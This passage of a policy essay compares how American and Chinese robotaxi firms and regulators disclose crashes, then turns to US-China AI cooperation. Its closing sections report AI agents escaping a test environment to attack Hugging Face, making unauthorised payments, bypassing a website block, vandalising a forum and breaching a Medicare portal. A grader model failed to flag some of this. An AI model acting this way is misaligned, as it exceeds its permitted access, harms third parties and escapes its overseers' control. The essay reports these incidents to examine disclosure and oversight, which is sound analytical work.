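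Unrest can halt American robotaxis as well. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators burned or smashed at least six Waymo cars. Activists claimed that police had access to the cars' camera footage. Waymo suspended its service downtown and paused again during later protests. The company made that decision itself to protect its property, so it is again little evidence of how Waymo treats the risk of a crash.

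### Pony.ai in California

On 28 October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car in Fremont switched off its automated driving system while moving. Less than two and a half seconds later, it hit a street sign on the central reservation. Nobody was hurt.

Pony.ai explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Computers store fractions with limited precision, so a result can be very slightly off. A diagnostic check found a harmless error of this kind in the car's location data, treated it as a sign that the car was lost, and shut the system down.

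Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day. But the repair it described only made the check ignore rounding errors. Pony.ai didn't mention changing what the car did after a failed check, which was to shut down while moving instead of steering itself to a stop. A real location fault might have had the same result.

Pony.ai took longer to satisfy the regulator. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists four reports that the company filed on the crash, the first on 12 November and the last on 15 December. According to Land Line's *NHTSA investigating autonomous truck tech company following crash*, the rules at the time required a report within one day for certain crashes, and Pony.ai took 15 days. Reports on minor crashes weren't due until the middle of the following month, so the first report may have been on time if the car didn't need towing. Pony.ai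 described its reporting as "a good faith effort" to comply, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA to Review if Pony.ai Complied With Crash Reporting Order* (2022). NHTSA opened an audit of whether the reports were timely and accurate, but no result appears to be public.

Pony.ai issued the recall only after NHTSA prompted it. The agency told the company on 24 February 2022 that it believed the system had a safety defect, and Pony.ai filed the notice a week later. The company stressed in the notice that it owned every affected car, had never sold the software and had never taken it out of California. This emphasis suggests that its lawyers doubted that recall law applied.

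California was harsher on Pony.ai than China was. It suspended the company's driverless testing permit six months after issuing it, its first suspension of such a permit (South China Morning Post, *California suspends Pony.ai’s driverless testing permit after solo collision*). In May 2022, the state also took away Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, because of concerns about the driving records of three of its 71 drivers. Pony.ai had just obtained a taxi licence in China and hoped to start charging fares in Guangzhou that year (Wessling, 2022, *California DMV suspends another Pony.ai test permit*). The company said that testing in China remained normal (quoted in Li, 2022).

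After a crash that damaged a street sign in Fremont, the public can read which versions of Pony.ai's software had a fault, what the fault was and when the company fixed it. Nothing similar seems to be public about any Pony.ai crash in China, where its cars have driven tens of millions of kilometres. The most likely reason is that American law required public disclosure and Chinese law doesn't. The disclosure reflects compliance more than openness, since Pony.ai fixed the fault without being told to but published the details only when NHTSA insisted.

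### Shladover's criticism

The other Chinese companies offer less to compare. Baidu and WeRide were among seven that drove more than 450,000 test miles (720,000 km) in California in 2022, according to The China Project's *Chinese autonomous vehicle testing in California is coming under growing scrutiny*. Neither appears to have had a suspension or recall like Pony.ai's, so their testing there doesn't show how candid they would be in that situation.

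Steven Shladover, a Berkeley engineer who has worked with California's regulators, told The Wire China that data from the Chinese programmes indicated that the companies "did not really understand the safety implications of what they were doing". He also argued that a company's commitment to safety is questionable if it has no proper safety management system. This is the most direct criticism of Chinese companies' habits by someone who has seen their data, and it concerns understanding and management rather than disclosure.

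None of the companies seems to have answered him publicly, perhaps because he didn't name any. They could reasonably reply that their small American test programmes were a poor guide to their main operations, and that the P3 consultants who later rode in Pony.ai's and WeRide's cars rated them close to Waymo's. The crash record can't settle the question. Chinese-owned cars had driven a total of 1.8 million miles in California since 2017, according to Fortune (2024). Average drivers in Waymo's benchmark would have about seven injury crashes over that distance, which is too few to rank several companies. Many of the test cars also had safety drivers to prevent crashes.

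Shladover doesn't reserve his criticism for Chinese companies, either, since his study with Chen contradicted Cruise's safety claims.

Strict rules may also affect which companies remain to be studied. George Washington University's *Unpacking the Shift in California's Driverless Car Landscape* (2024) discusses the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi's departure from California's testing programme. In it, the engineering professor John Helveston suggested that the departure might have had more to do with the fallout from Cruise than with US-China relations. If companies that dislike scrutiny leave, those that remain will look more open than the industry as a whole.

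### The same technology in Singapore and elsewhere

A minor crash in Singapore adds a third government to the comparison. The Land Transport Authority's announcement, *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol*, describes shuttle routes that two local operators run with Chinese technology. Grab uses WeRide's system and ComfortDelGro uses Pony.ai's.

On 17 January 2026, a ComfortDelGro shuttle on a trial run hit a road divider and damaged its bumper. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. By 19 January, ComfortDelGro had announced that it would pause all its self-driving vehicles, according to Malay Mail (2026). The explanation at that point was that the shuttle had detected a small object on the road and prompted its safety operator to take over.

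Ten days later, the regulator corrected this account, saying the object wasn't on the road (LTA, 2026). The shuttle moved into the next lane as a precaution, and the safety officer on board, seeing no reason for the move, took manual control. A simulation indicated that the shuttle would probably have completed the manoeuvre safely without the intervention. Operations resumed on 30 January (Mothership, *Punggol self-driving shuttle bus hit road divider due to safety officer intervention*, 2026). The following week, the acting transport minister answered a question in parliament about the crash (Singapore Ministry of Transport, *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol*, 2026).

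The LTA is promoting these shuttles and reviewed the crash jointly with their operator, so a finding that clears the software deserves some scepticism. It is also fair to ask why the shuttle reacted to an object that wasn't in its way. Even so, the public got a specific cause within 12 days for a crash that dented a bumper, but still has none for the Wuhan outage after more than eight months.

Pony.ai's technology was involved in both the Fremont and the Singapore crashes, and in each case local authorities determined how much became public. Singapore is an especially useful comparison because most of its people are ethnically Chinese and its press is much less free than America's. A regulator's decision to publish may be enough to produce prompt disclosure, which evidently doesn't depend on a Western culture or hostile newspapers.

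The Middle East should be a much better test, since WeRide had 200 robotaxis there by early 2026, according to The Wire China. But there seems to be no public crash file or detailed account of a crash for its cars in Abu Dhabi. WeRide also had permits in eight countries by then, including France, and had recently received one for driverless operations in Switzerland. The permits show that regulators were satisfied, but not what evidence WeRide gave them. Baidu's tests in Hong Kong and Pony.ai's service in Zagreb don't appear to have produced a comparable incident either. London may eventually be more informative, because Waymo and Baidu both plan to operate there under the same rules.

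### Tesla under Chinese rules

Tesla has brought US technology to China, though only for driver assistance. Jian and colleagues mention that its Chinese trial of Full Self-Driving (FSD) led to repeated traffic violations, such as using the wrong lane or disobeying signals. The drivers received the penalty points and risked losing their licences. Level 2 systems are usually treated this way, and penalising drivers gives the manufacturer less reason to adapt its software to local road markings than fining the company would.

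If Tesla complies with China's Level 2 reporting rules, Chinese officials know how far its cars drive with the system on, which its American crash reports don't show. In March 2025, Tesla dropped "FSD" from the Chinese name of its driver-assistance feature while it was still contesting California's complaint about the name "Full Self-Driving". Its reason isn't clear, because it made the change before MIIT's April meeting on advertising, but the company evidently didn't regard the name as a matter of principle.

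Tesla doesn't seem to publish accounts of individual driver-assistance crashes in China. Like other carmakers there, it reports to ministries and tells the public little. The evidence is thin, but it fits the pattern from California and Singapore, where companies also adjust to the local authorities.

### Differences within each country

Waymo, Tesla and Cruise are all American companies, yet they handled bad news very differently under the same federal order, which suggests that national culture doesn't determine how companies treat risk. Fortune attributed Waymo's success partly to its being more cautious than Cruise or Uber. Alphabet's money allowed Waymo to be patient, but Cruise hurried even though it had General Motors' money.

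Chinese companies differ from one another just as visibly. Pony.ai, founded in 2016, took about nine years to build a fleet of a thousand robotaxis. A person familiar with the Zhuzhou crash told The Wire China that Hello tried to do in months what took others years. Both companies operated under the same national trial rules, although Pony.ai's main cities may have applied them more strictly than Zhuzhou did.

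Countries can differ in safety culture even if companies within each country also differ, just as two countries can differ in average height even though both have tall and short people. But there are too few companies to show such a difference reliably. If we ranked three American and three Chinese companies by candour, the three American companies would take the top places by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six come out on top. The real ranking would split much less clearly by country, since Cruise, an American company, would be close to the bottom.

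### What surveys of safety culture have found

Researchers have measured safety culture across countries by surveying staff. Some of the best data come from air traffic control, where people in different countries do much the same job with similar equipment. *Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) analysed answers from 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers in 17 European countries. Some of the questionnaire's 19 statements were about whether people who report incidents are treated fairly and whether the organisation encourages staff to voice concerns.

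On incident reporting, operational staff averaged 4.08 in northern Europe and 2.26 in southern Europe, apparently on a five-point scale. Southern managers averaged 3.55, and the gap between them and southern operational staff was twice the gap between northern and southern managers. A person's place in the hierarchy could matter as much as the country. The regional averages also need some caution because, although the statements related to one another in much the same way everywhere, operational staff's responses failed a stricter statistical test of whether average scores mean the same thing in each region.

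Reader and colleagues then compared the scores with five national traits defined by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, including power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with unfamiliar or ambiguous situations). All five had small to moderate negative correlations with safety culture. The strongest at the country level was −0.40, between uncertainty avoidance and incident reporting. Squaring that gives 0.16, so the trait statistically accounts for about 16% of the variation in people's answers, and even that 16% may reflect differences in wealth, training or law that go along with the trait.

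Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, surveyed a larger group of 13,616 staff in 21 countries and again found lower safety culture scores where uncertainty avoidance was higher. Tear and Reader (2018), in *Safety culture and power*, used 13,573 responses and found that managers view safety more favorably than frontline staff do, especially in countries that accept more hierarchy. If the same is true in China, Robin Li's view of Apollo Go's safety may differ even more from its engineers' views than an American executive's would from those of their own engineers.

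None of these surveys covered the United States or China. Extrapolating from Hofstede's published scores for the two countries gives conflicting predictions.

| Trait | Correlation with incident reporting in Europe | China compared with the US | What this would predict for reporting in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.28 | Much higher | Worse |
| Collectivism | −0.19 | Higher | Worse |
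| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.40 | Lower | Better |
| Short-term orientation | −0.34 | Lower | Better |
| Masculinity (emphasis on competition) | −0.28 | Similar | Little difference |

Someone could cite the first row to support a prior belief that Chinese hierarchy suppresses bad news, or the third to support the opposite belief. Many researchers also dispute whether a handful of scores can describe a country. Reader and colleagues measured what staff said about safety, not accidents, so a low score doesn't show that an organisation is dangerous.

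The researchers did not name individual countries when they reported the scores because, they explained, a poor published score could lead organisations to hide problems or press staff to give favourable answers. This complicates any argument that judges a safety culture by how much it makes public. A confidential system can encourage people to report mistakes if they trust whoever reads the reports. China's robotaxi companies report serious crashes to officials confidentially, which might have this advantage, but outsiders cannot check whether staff feel safe enough to be frank.

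### How much each explanation can carry

Reporting law can explain most of the gap in public crash data. Pony.ai's faults became public where the law required disclosure, and Tesla's Chinese data go to ministries because Chinese law requires it. Lawsuits add to the American record, mostly in serious cases and long after the event. Neither reporting law nor lawsuits can explain what companies disclose voluntarily. Waymo appears to have chosen to be open, which its good results make easier, and no Chinese operator has yet done the same.

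Officials' powers and their fear of unrest can explain much of the difference in how widely the two governments halt services. Chinese ministries can pause a whole industry informally, and they have done so once to calm the public and once, reportedly, after an outage that angered people. The second pause may also have been sound safety policy.

The silence over Wuhan is the hardest part to explain by law. After regulators reportedly finished their review, no known rule stopped Baidu or the city from publishing a cause. Official control of information and Baidu's commercial interest in moving on probably explain much of the silence. Cruise's behaviour in 2023 suggests that an American company might also have tried to stay silent, but American officials would have made that difficult.

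Law and culture may not be separate explanations, since a society that distrusts companies and officials may write disclosure laws because of that distrust. The IAEA's broad use of "safety culture", which includes regulators, would count those laws as part of the culture. Culture may therefore help explain why the two systems differ in the first place. But rules can change much faster than a nation's attitudes to authority, and companies seem to follow the rules. The United States had no federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles before 2021, and China's detailed Level 2 reporting rules date from 2025.

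National culture remains a possible influence, but there is little separate evidence for it. It could matter inside companies, for example by affecting whether a junior engineer in Wuhan or Mountain View feels able to tell a director that a software update isn't ready. To find out, researchers could adapt the air traffic questionnaire and give it to engineers, safety drivers and remote staff in both countries. They would probably have to promise not to name the companies.

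## What does the record imply for cooperation between the two governments?

If law explains much of the difference in what companies disclose, governments can narrow it by agreeing on common rules. American and Chinese officials have already helped write the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted on 24 June 2026. The drafting group's six co-chairs came from the United States, China, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Commission.

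### What the UN regulation asks of a manufacturer

The regulation requires a manufacturer to show that its system is free from "unreasonable risk", as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. It does not set a maximum crash rate. A car losing its connection to its operator's servers, which may be what happened in Wuhan, can illustrate the main requirements.

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, with procedures for finding and controlling risks from design through years of service. Someone at the company would have to be responsible for deciding what a disconnected car does, and auditors would check that a procedure for this existed and that staff followed it. The manufacturer also needs a safety case, in which it might claim that a disconnected car can get out of traffic, argue that the car's cameras and steering work without the servers, and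 offer test results as evidence.

Those tests have to be credible, so a company that simulates ten thousand lost connections must show that its simulator behaves enough like the real car. After launch, the company must monitor its cars, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards. Each car also needs a recorder. In May 2026, the drafters proposed storing images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. Such a recording would likely have captured at least part of the dragging in the Cruise crash, which probably lasted only a few seconds.

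The draft also dealt with the Cruise crash more directly, by requiring a car to stay still after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that help can take a long time to arrive in some places. The objection is reasonable for an empty rural road but weak when someone may be under the car.

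The biggest omission is remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it among the topics the drafters left for later, although remote staff were central to the San Francisco stoppage and the school-bus incident in Austin. The drafting group has three more years to work on such gaps, and GlobalAutoRegs mentions plans for at least two rounds of amendments.

### Who voted for it, and what they promised

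Governments made the regulation under a 1998 agreement that requires consensus, so an objection from either the United States or China could have blocked it. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), both voted in favour, as did the European Union, Russia and eight others. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

Before that vote, the drafters held 11 hybrid meetings and 24 online ones in two years. NHTSA led the American delegation and MIIT organised much of the Chinese contribution, so the agencies that regulate robotaxis at home were also negotiating with each other. Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported that China submitted dozens of technical proposals and shared test data from closed courses and public roads. The claim in its full headline that China led the effort overstates the role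 of one of six co-chairs. The two countries evidently managed to do detailed technical work together even while the US Department of Transportation was describing its policy on automated driving as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

A yes vote doesn't oblige a government to adopt the regulation. Under the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998), a country that votes in favour must put the regulation through its own lawmaking process and try to decide quickly. If it decides against adoption, it must explain why in writing within 60 days of the decision. If it hasn't decided after a year, it must report on its progress every year. The first such report would be due by late August 2027.

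China has made considerable progress toward applying the regulation. Its delegate told a UN meeting in January that China's 2027 national standard was based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions added, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). After the June vote, the Chinese delegate said China was willing to implement the regulation, while the American delegate thanked its drafters.

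The United States will probably never copy the UN text into law. Sidley thinks it "almost certainly will not", mainly because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and the UN text is deliberately flexible. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported a yes vote but pointed out that NHTSA has no legal power to approve a safety case before a car goes on sale. It also worried that victims' lawyers would obtain safety cases and use them in court. NHTSA could still adopt parts of the regulation. The "behavioral competencies" it plans to define and test also appear in the UN text, though the carmakers consider the UN version too vague to measure.

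### Why an approval in one country doesn't count in the other

Neither country has to accept the other's approvals. Mutual recognition comes from a separate 1958 UN agreement, which neither has joined. Under that agreement, if the Dutch authority approves a type of headlamp, Germany accepts the approval without testing it again. The forum adopted a parallel version of the automated driving rules, Regulation No. 185, for the agreement's members. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the technical requirements are the same but only Regulation No. 185 carries mutual recognition. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent after receiving the draft in July.

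If a Chinese assessor accepted Baidu's safety case in 2027, California would have no duty to act on the assessment, even if Baidu or the Chinese government shared it. The 1998 agreement lets a country accept foreign products that meet a global regulation but does not require it to. Carmakers have asked whether a safety audit in one country will count in another, and the drafters have listed mutual recognition as a topic for later.

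The agreement also does not require governments to exchange crash reports. They must tell the UN what they have done with the regulation, but oversight of their own roads is left to them. The main benefit for cooperation is that regulators in both countries now have a common vocabulary and a list of documents that a careful company should have.

### What the security rules block

A Chinese driving system that met every UN requirement would still be barred from American roads. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against importing or selling passenger vehicles with automated driving or connectivity software from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Chinese-controlled manufacturers can't avoid the rule by building connected cars in the United States.

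The rule is meant to stop a foreign government from collecting data from the cars or interfering with them remotely. The concern is plausible. The Wuhan outage was apparently an accident, but someone with access to a fleet's servers might be able to cause a similar one on purpose. A safety case about ordinary faults wouldn't remove that risk, because the government is worried about who controls the supplier.

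The Commerce Department's rule covers products and doesn't prevent an American official from telling a Chinese official why a car crashed. Restrictions on data are more relevant to cooperation, and both countries have them. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited commercial transfers of bulk personal data to recipients linked to China. For precise location data, "bulk" means data from more than 1,000 devices, and removing people's names doesn't exempt it. The rule exempts official government business.

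China's limits are broader. Its 2021 rules on vehicle data classify some information as "important", including images from outside the car that show faces or number plates, and traffic data from around military sites. Companies must store important data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. The Data Security Law, also from 2021, forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If NHTSA asked Pony.ai for the log of a crash in Guangzhou, the company would probably need the Chinese government's permission to hand it over, even if the log contained nothing sensitive.

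China has loosened one of these limits. ChinaTalk reports that new guidelines exempt vehicle data collected abroad from the security assessments. If a WeRide car crashed in Abu Dhabi, the company could therefore send the data to its engineers in China and then to a foreign regulator more easily than it could send that regulator data from Guangzhou.

| Safety information | Main obstacle | Prospects for sharing |
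|---|---|---|
| Written description of a fault and its repair | Company secrecy; Chinese approval if a foreign agency asks for stored data | Good |
| National totals of crashes and distance | The United States doesn't collect the distance; China doesn't publish its figures | Good, if both governments want it |
| Crash data from a third country | Local privacy law | Fairly good |
| Location records from a large American fleet | Justice Department rule | Poor between companies; possible between governments |
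| Raw video from Chinese streets | Security assessment | Poor |

The first row contains most of what a regulator needs to prevent a repeat accident. In its 2022 recall notice, Pony.ai explained its rounding fault in a few sentences. From that explanation, an engineer at another company could look for the same mistake without seeing any video, map or passenger record.

Both governments have a practical reason to start with such descriptions, because each country's industry uses parts from the other. ChinaTalk notes that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide use Nvidia chips, while Waymo's next-generation robotaxi is a Chinese-made Zeekr with a CATL battery. A flaw in the chip or the battery could affect fleets in both countries, and either regulator could warn the other without discussing anyone's driving software.

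### What happened when the two countries investigated an air crash together

Cooperation in aviation goes much further than warnings about parts. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. The investigation's purpose is to prevent accidents, and the annex keeps it separate from deciding blame.

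Under the annex, the lead country should also send a preliminary report to the other countries involved within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if possible. If it needs longer, it should issue a public statement on each anniversary. Foreign representatives may not disclose the investigation's findings without the lead country's consent.

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. China's aviation authority, the CAAC, led the investigation. Because Boeing had designed and built the aircraft in the United States, the NTSB appointed a representative, and the FAA, Boeing and the engine maker CFM provided advisers. American investigators travelled to China despite its pandemic restrictions, and the NTSB's laboratory in Washington helped recover the cockpit voice recording.

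The CAAC published a summary of its preliminary report 30 days after the crash, describing the flight, the crew's qualifications and the weather but giving no cause. In May 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to people familiar with American officials' early assessment, someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into its dive. The CAAC has not confirmed this. In anniversary statements in 2023 and 2024, it said that investigators had found nothing wrong with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather. It appears to have issued no anniversary statements since, and no final report appears to be public.

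This cooperation worked for American officials but failed the victims' families and the Chinese public, because the treaty secured access for foreign experts but not publication of the findings. Thousands of 737-800s were in service, and American officials urgently needed to know whether the design had a dangerous fault. They got enough access to form a view. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Reuters in May 2022 that the investigation had found nothing requiring urgent action.

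An equivalent treaty for robotaxis would probably also have had a mixed effect after the Wuhan outage. Under aviation's timetable, a preliminary report would have been due by 30 April 2026 and a final one by the end of March 2027. Wuhan's officials could therefore still publish their findings within the time an air crash investigation is supposed to take.

Another aviation rule, in Annex 8, would have been more useful. It requires the country that designed an aircraft to send essential safety information to countries where that type is registered. If a similar rule applied to driving software, China would have to tell authorities in Dubai and London about any fault found in Wuhan that might affect Baidu's cars in those cities, even if it did not tell the public.

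Aviation cooperation works partly because China flies American aircraft. The two countries depend much less on each other's driving software, and the Commerce Department's rule will keep that dependence low. A joint robotaxi investigation is therefore more likely in a third country. London is a good candidate because Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who look for safety lessons without assigning blame. American and Chinese experts could work on the same case there under rules that neither government controls.

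### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have also begun to discuss AI more generally, but have produced far less in writing. According to Fudan University, the idea of an official AI dialogue dates to a presidential meeting in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In the vehicle talks, by contrast, regulators from both countries worked on the same text for years.

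Since then, the two sides have often announced different things, or announced the same thing in different ways.

| Date | Outcome | Who announced it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | White House, in its written summary of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
| May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | China, as a formal summit outcome; President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, informally |
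| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | United States, after a summit |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump, without details |
| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China, in its account of the talks |
| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent; in no written statement released after the talks |

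The May entry comes from Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, both of which noted that Washington had made no formal announcement of its own. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to the United States. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), then covered the American announcement of the dialogue and the incident channel. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind.)

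The November talks took place in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported Trump's remark about guardrails and China's wording on human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported Bessent's claim and noted that the written statements omitted it. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but a commitment that only one side has mentioned, and only aloud, gives neither government much to hold the other to.

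The incident channel is the most promising of these outcomes because it could be useful even if the two governments agree on little else. No detailed terms appear to be public. For the channel to work, the governments would need to specify which events count, how soon each side must report them and which office responds. Choosing the office may be harder than it sounds, since the Asia Society warns that many agencies with overlapping mandates will be involved. For vehicles, NHTSA and MIIT are obvious counterparts.

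### Vehicle practices that could carry over

Experience with vehicles suggests that even a simple definition of an incident takes work. The draft UN regulation counted injuries that needed "medical attention". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that this could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and asked for the American thresholds instead, such as a trip to hospital. The choice of threshold could easily double one country's count with no increase in crashes. Governments are still working on a guide to the regulation that includes reporting templates and thresholds, and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guide gives both countries an early chance to make their crash figures comparable.

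AI incidents are harder to define because many leave no physical damage. A useful definition would list events that an outsider could recognise, such as an AI system accessing another organisation's computers without permission. It should also cover failures that hurt nobody, as was apparently the case with the stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco.

Deadlines carry over more easily. China's 24-hour deadline for reporting a fatal robotaxi crash and aviation's 30-day deadline for a preliminary report suit different stages of an investigation. On the first day, a government can say what happened and whether it is still happening, but it shouldn't have to explain the cause until later in the month. If the first message had to include a cause, officials would either delay it or guess. Cruise's early statements are also a good reason to make corrections routine.

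Exchanging anonymised causes of incidents would be the most valuable practice and the hardest to arrange. Aviation again has a model in the system NASA has run since 1976, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others, removes their names and publishes the lessons. China's aviation industry also has a confidential reporting system, so neither country would have to invent the idea or persuade its engineers to accept a foreign one.

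Anonymity is much weaker when there are only a few companies. Readers would recognise a report about 100 robotaxis stopping in a large Chinese city. The report could instead leave out the place, date and number of cars, and include only that vehicles stopped in traffic after losing a server connection and that the operator now makes them pull over before stopping. Other companies would still learn what to test. The same approach could work for AI incidents, though there are also few leading developers, and attackers could use some descriptions to cause the same failure. Those descriptions would have to stay private until the affected companies had fixed the problem.

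A direct exchange of causes between the two governments would also be lopsided, because American recall notices are already public and Chinese officials can read about Waymo's faults without offering anything in return. The United States should keep publishing the notices rather than withhold them as leverage, since its own companies and passengers benefit from them. It would do better to press for regular summaries of causes from every country that voted for the UN regulation. China has said it is willing to implement that regulation, and manufacturers that follow it will already be reporting safety problems to their own governments.

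## Can robotaxi evidence tell either country whether to trust the other's frontier AI safety claims?

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), several leading American developers have said they could support slowing or pausing work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their support depends on developers in other countries, including China, also stopping on terms everyone can verify. Such an agreement would require each country to judge what the other's developers say about their models. The robotaxi record might help, but the developers' own conduct is more direct evidence.

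### What American developers disclose

American developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. The report might describe how well the model finds unknown software flaws and list times the model misbehaved in testing. Many developers also have a safety framework, which sets out the tests and precautions they intend to use as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

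Counts of AI incidents, like counts of robotaxi crashes, can mislead because some companies report failures much more fully than others. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an evaluator's collection of cases involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as browsing websites and running programs. Of the 24 incidents it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. On a simple count, Anthropic's agents look seven times worse than OpenAI's, and Chinese agents appear to have had no incidents.

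OpenAI began publishing incidents regularly only after a very public failure. In July 2026, agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then set up a disclosure page, which listed 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In another, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The agent's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but a second model that graded its work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem.

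OpenAI initially did not disclose at least one other case, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. After outside researchers documented the edits, the company said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had refused to answer. Later in September, OpenAI published reports of six more incidents, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The reports are frank, but OpenAI disclosed much of this information after outsiders had found something.

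### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, the team emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

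Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the system's owner. NHTSA gives a robotaxi company five days to report a serious crash after learning of it, and China's trial rules allow 24 hours.

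OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, and it said it had no evidence that the agent had read patient records. That makes the first delay easier to excuse than the second. But the first is more worrying for anyone deciding whether to trust a developer, because a company can be honest about its models and still be wrong if it hasn't noticed what they do.

### Reporting laws and outside assessors

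California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, usually within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably excludes an agent vandalising a forum. This is consistent with Fortune's statement that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose the forum incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline from 2027, and the Future of Life Institute also lists obligations under an Illinois law, SB 315.

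California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. Only officials will read the full reports, which is roughly how China handles robotaxi crashes. The European Union's AI Act also requires reports to officials, within 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German forum but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

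Outside assessors give the public more information. Fortune (2026) reported that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack in August, on the same day that OpenAI published its own 37-page account. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. No robotaxi company in either country appears to offer outsiders as much.

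The federal government is also promoting audits. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Dates for control standards and board reviews will follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. The accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped voluntary pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits.

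### What Chinese developers disclose

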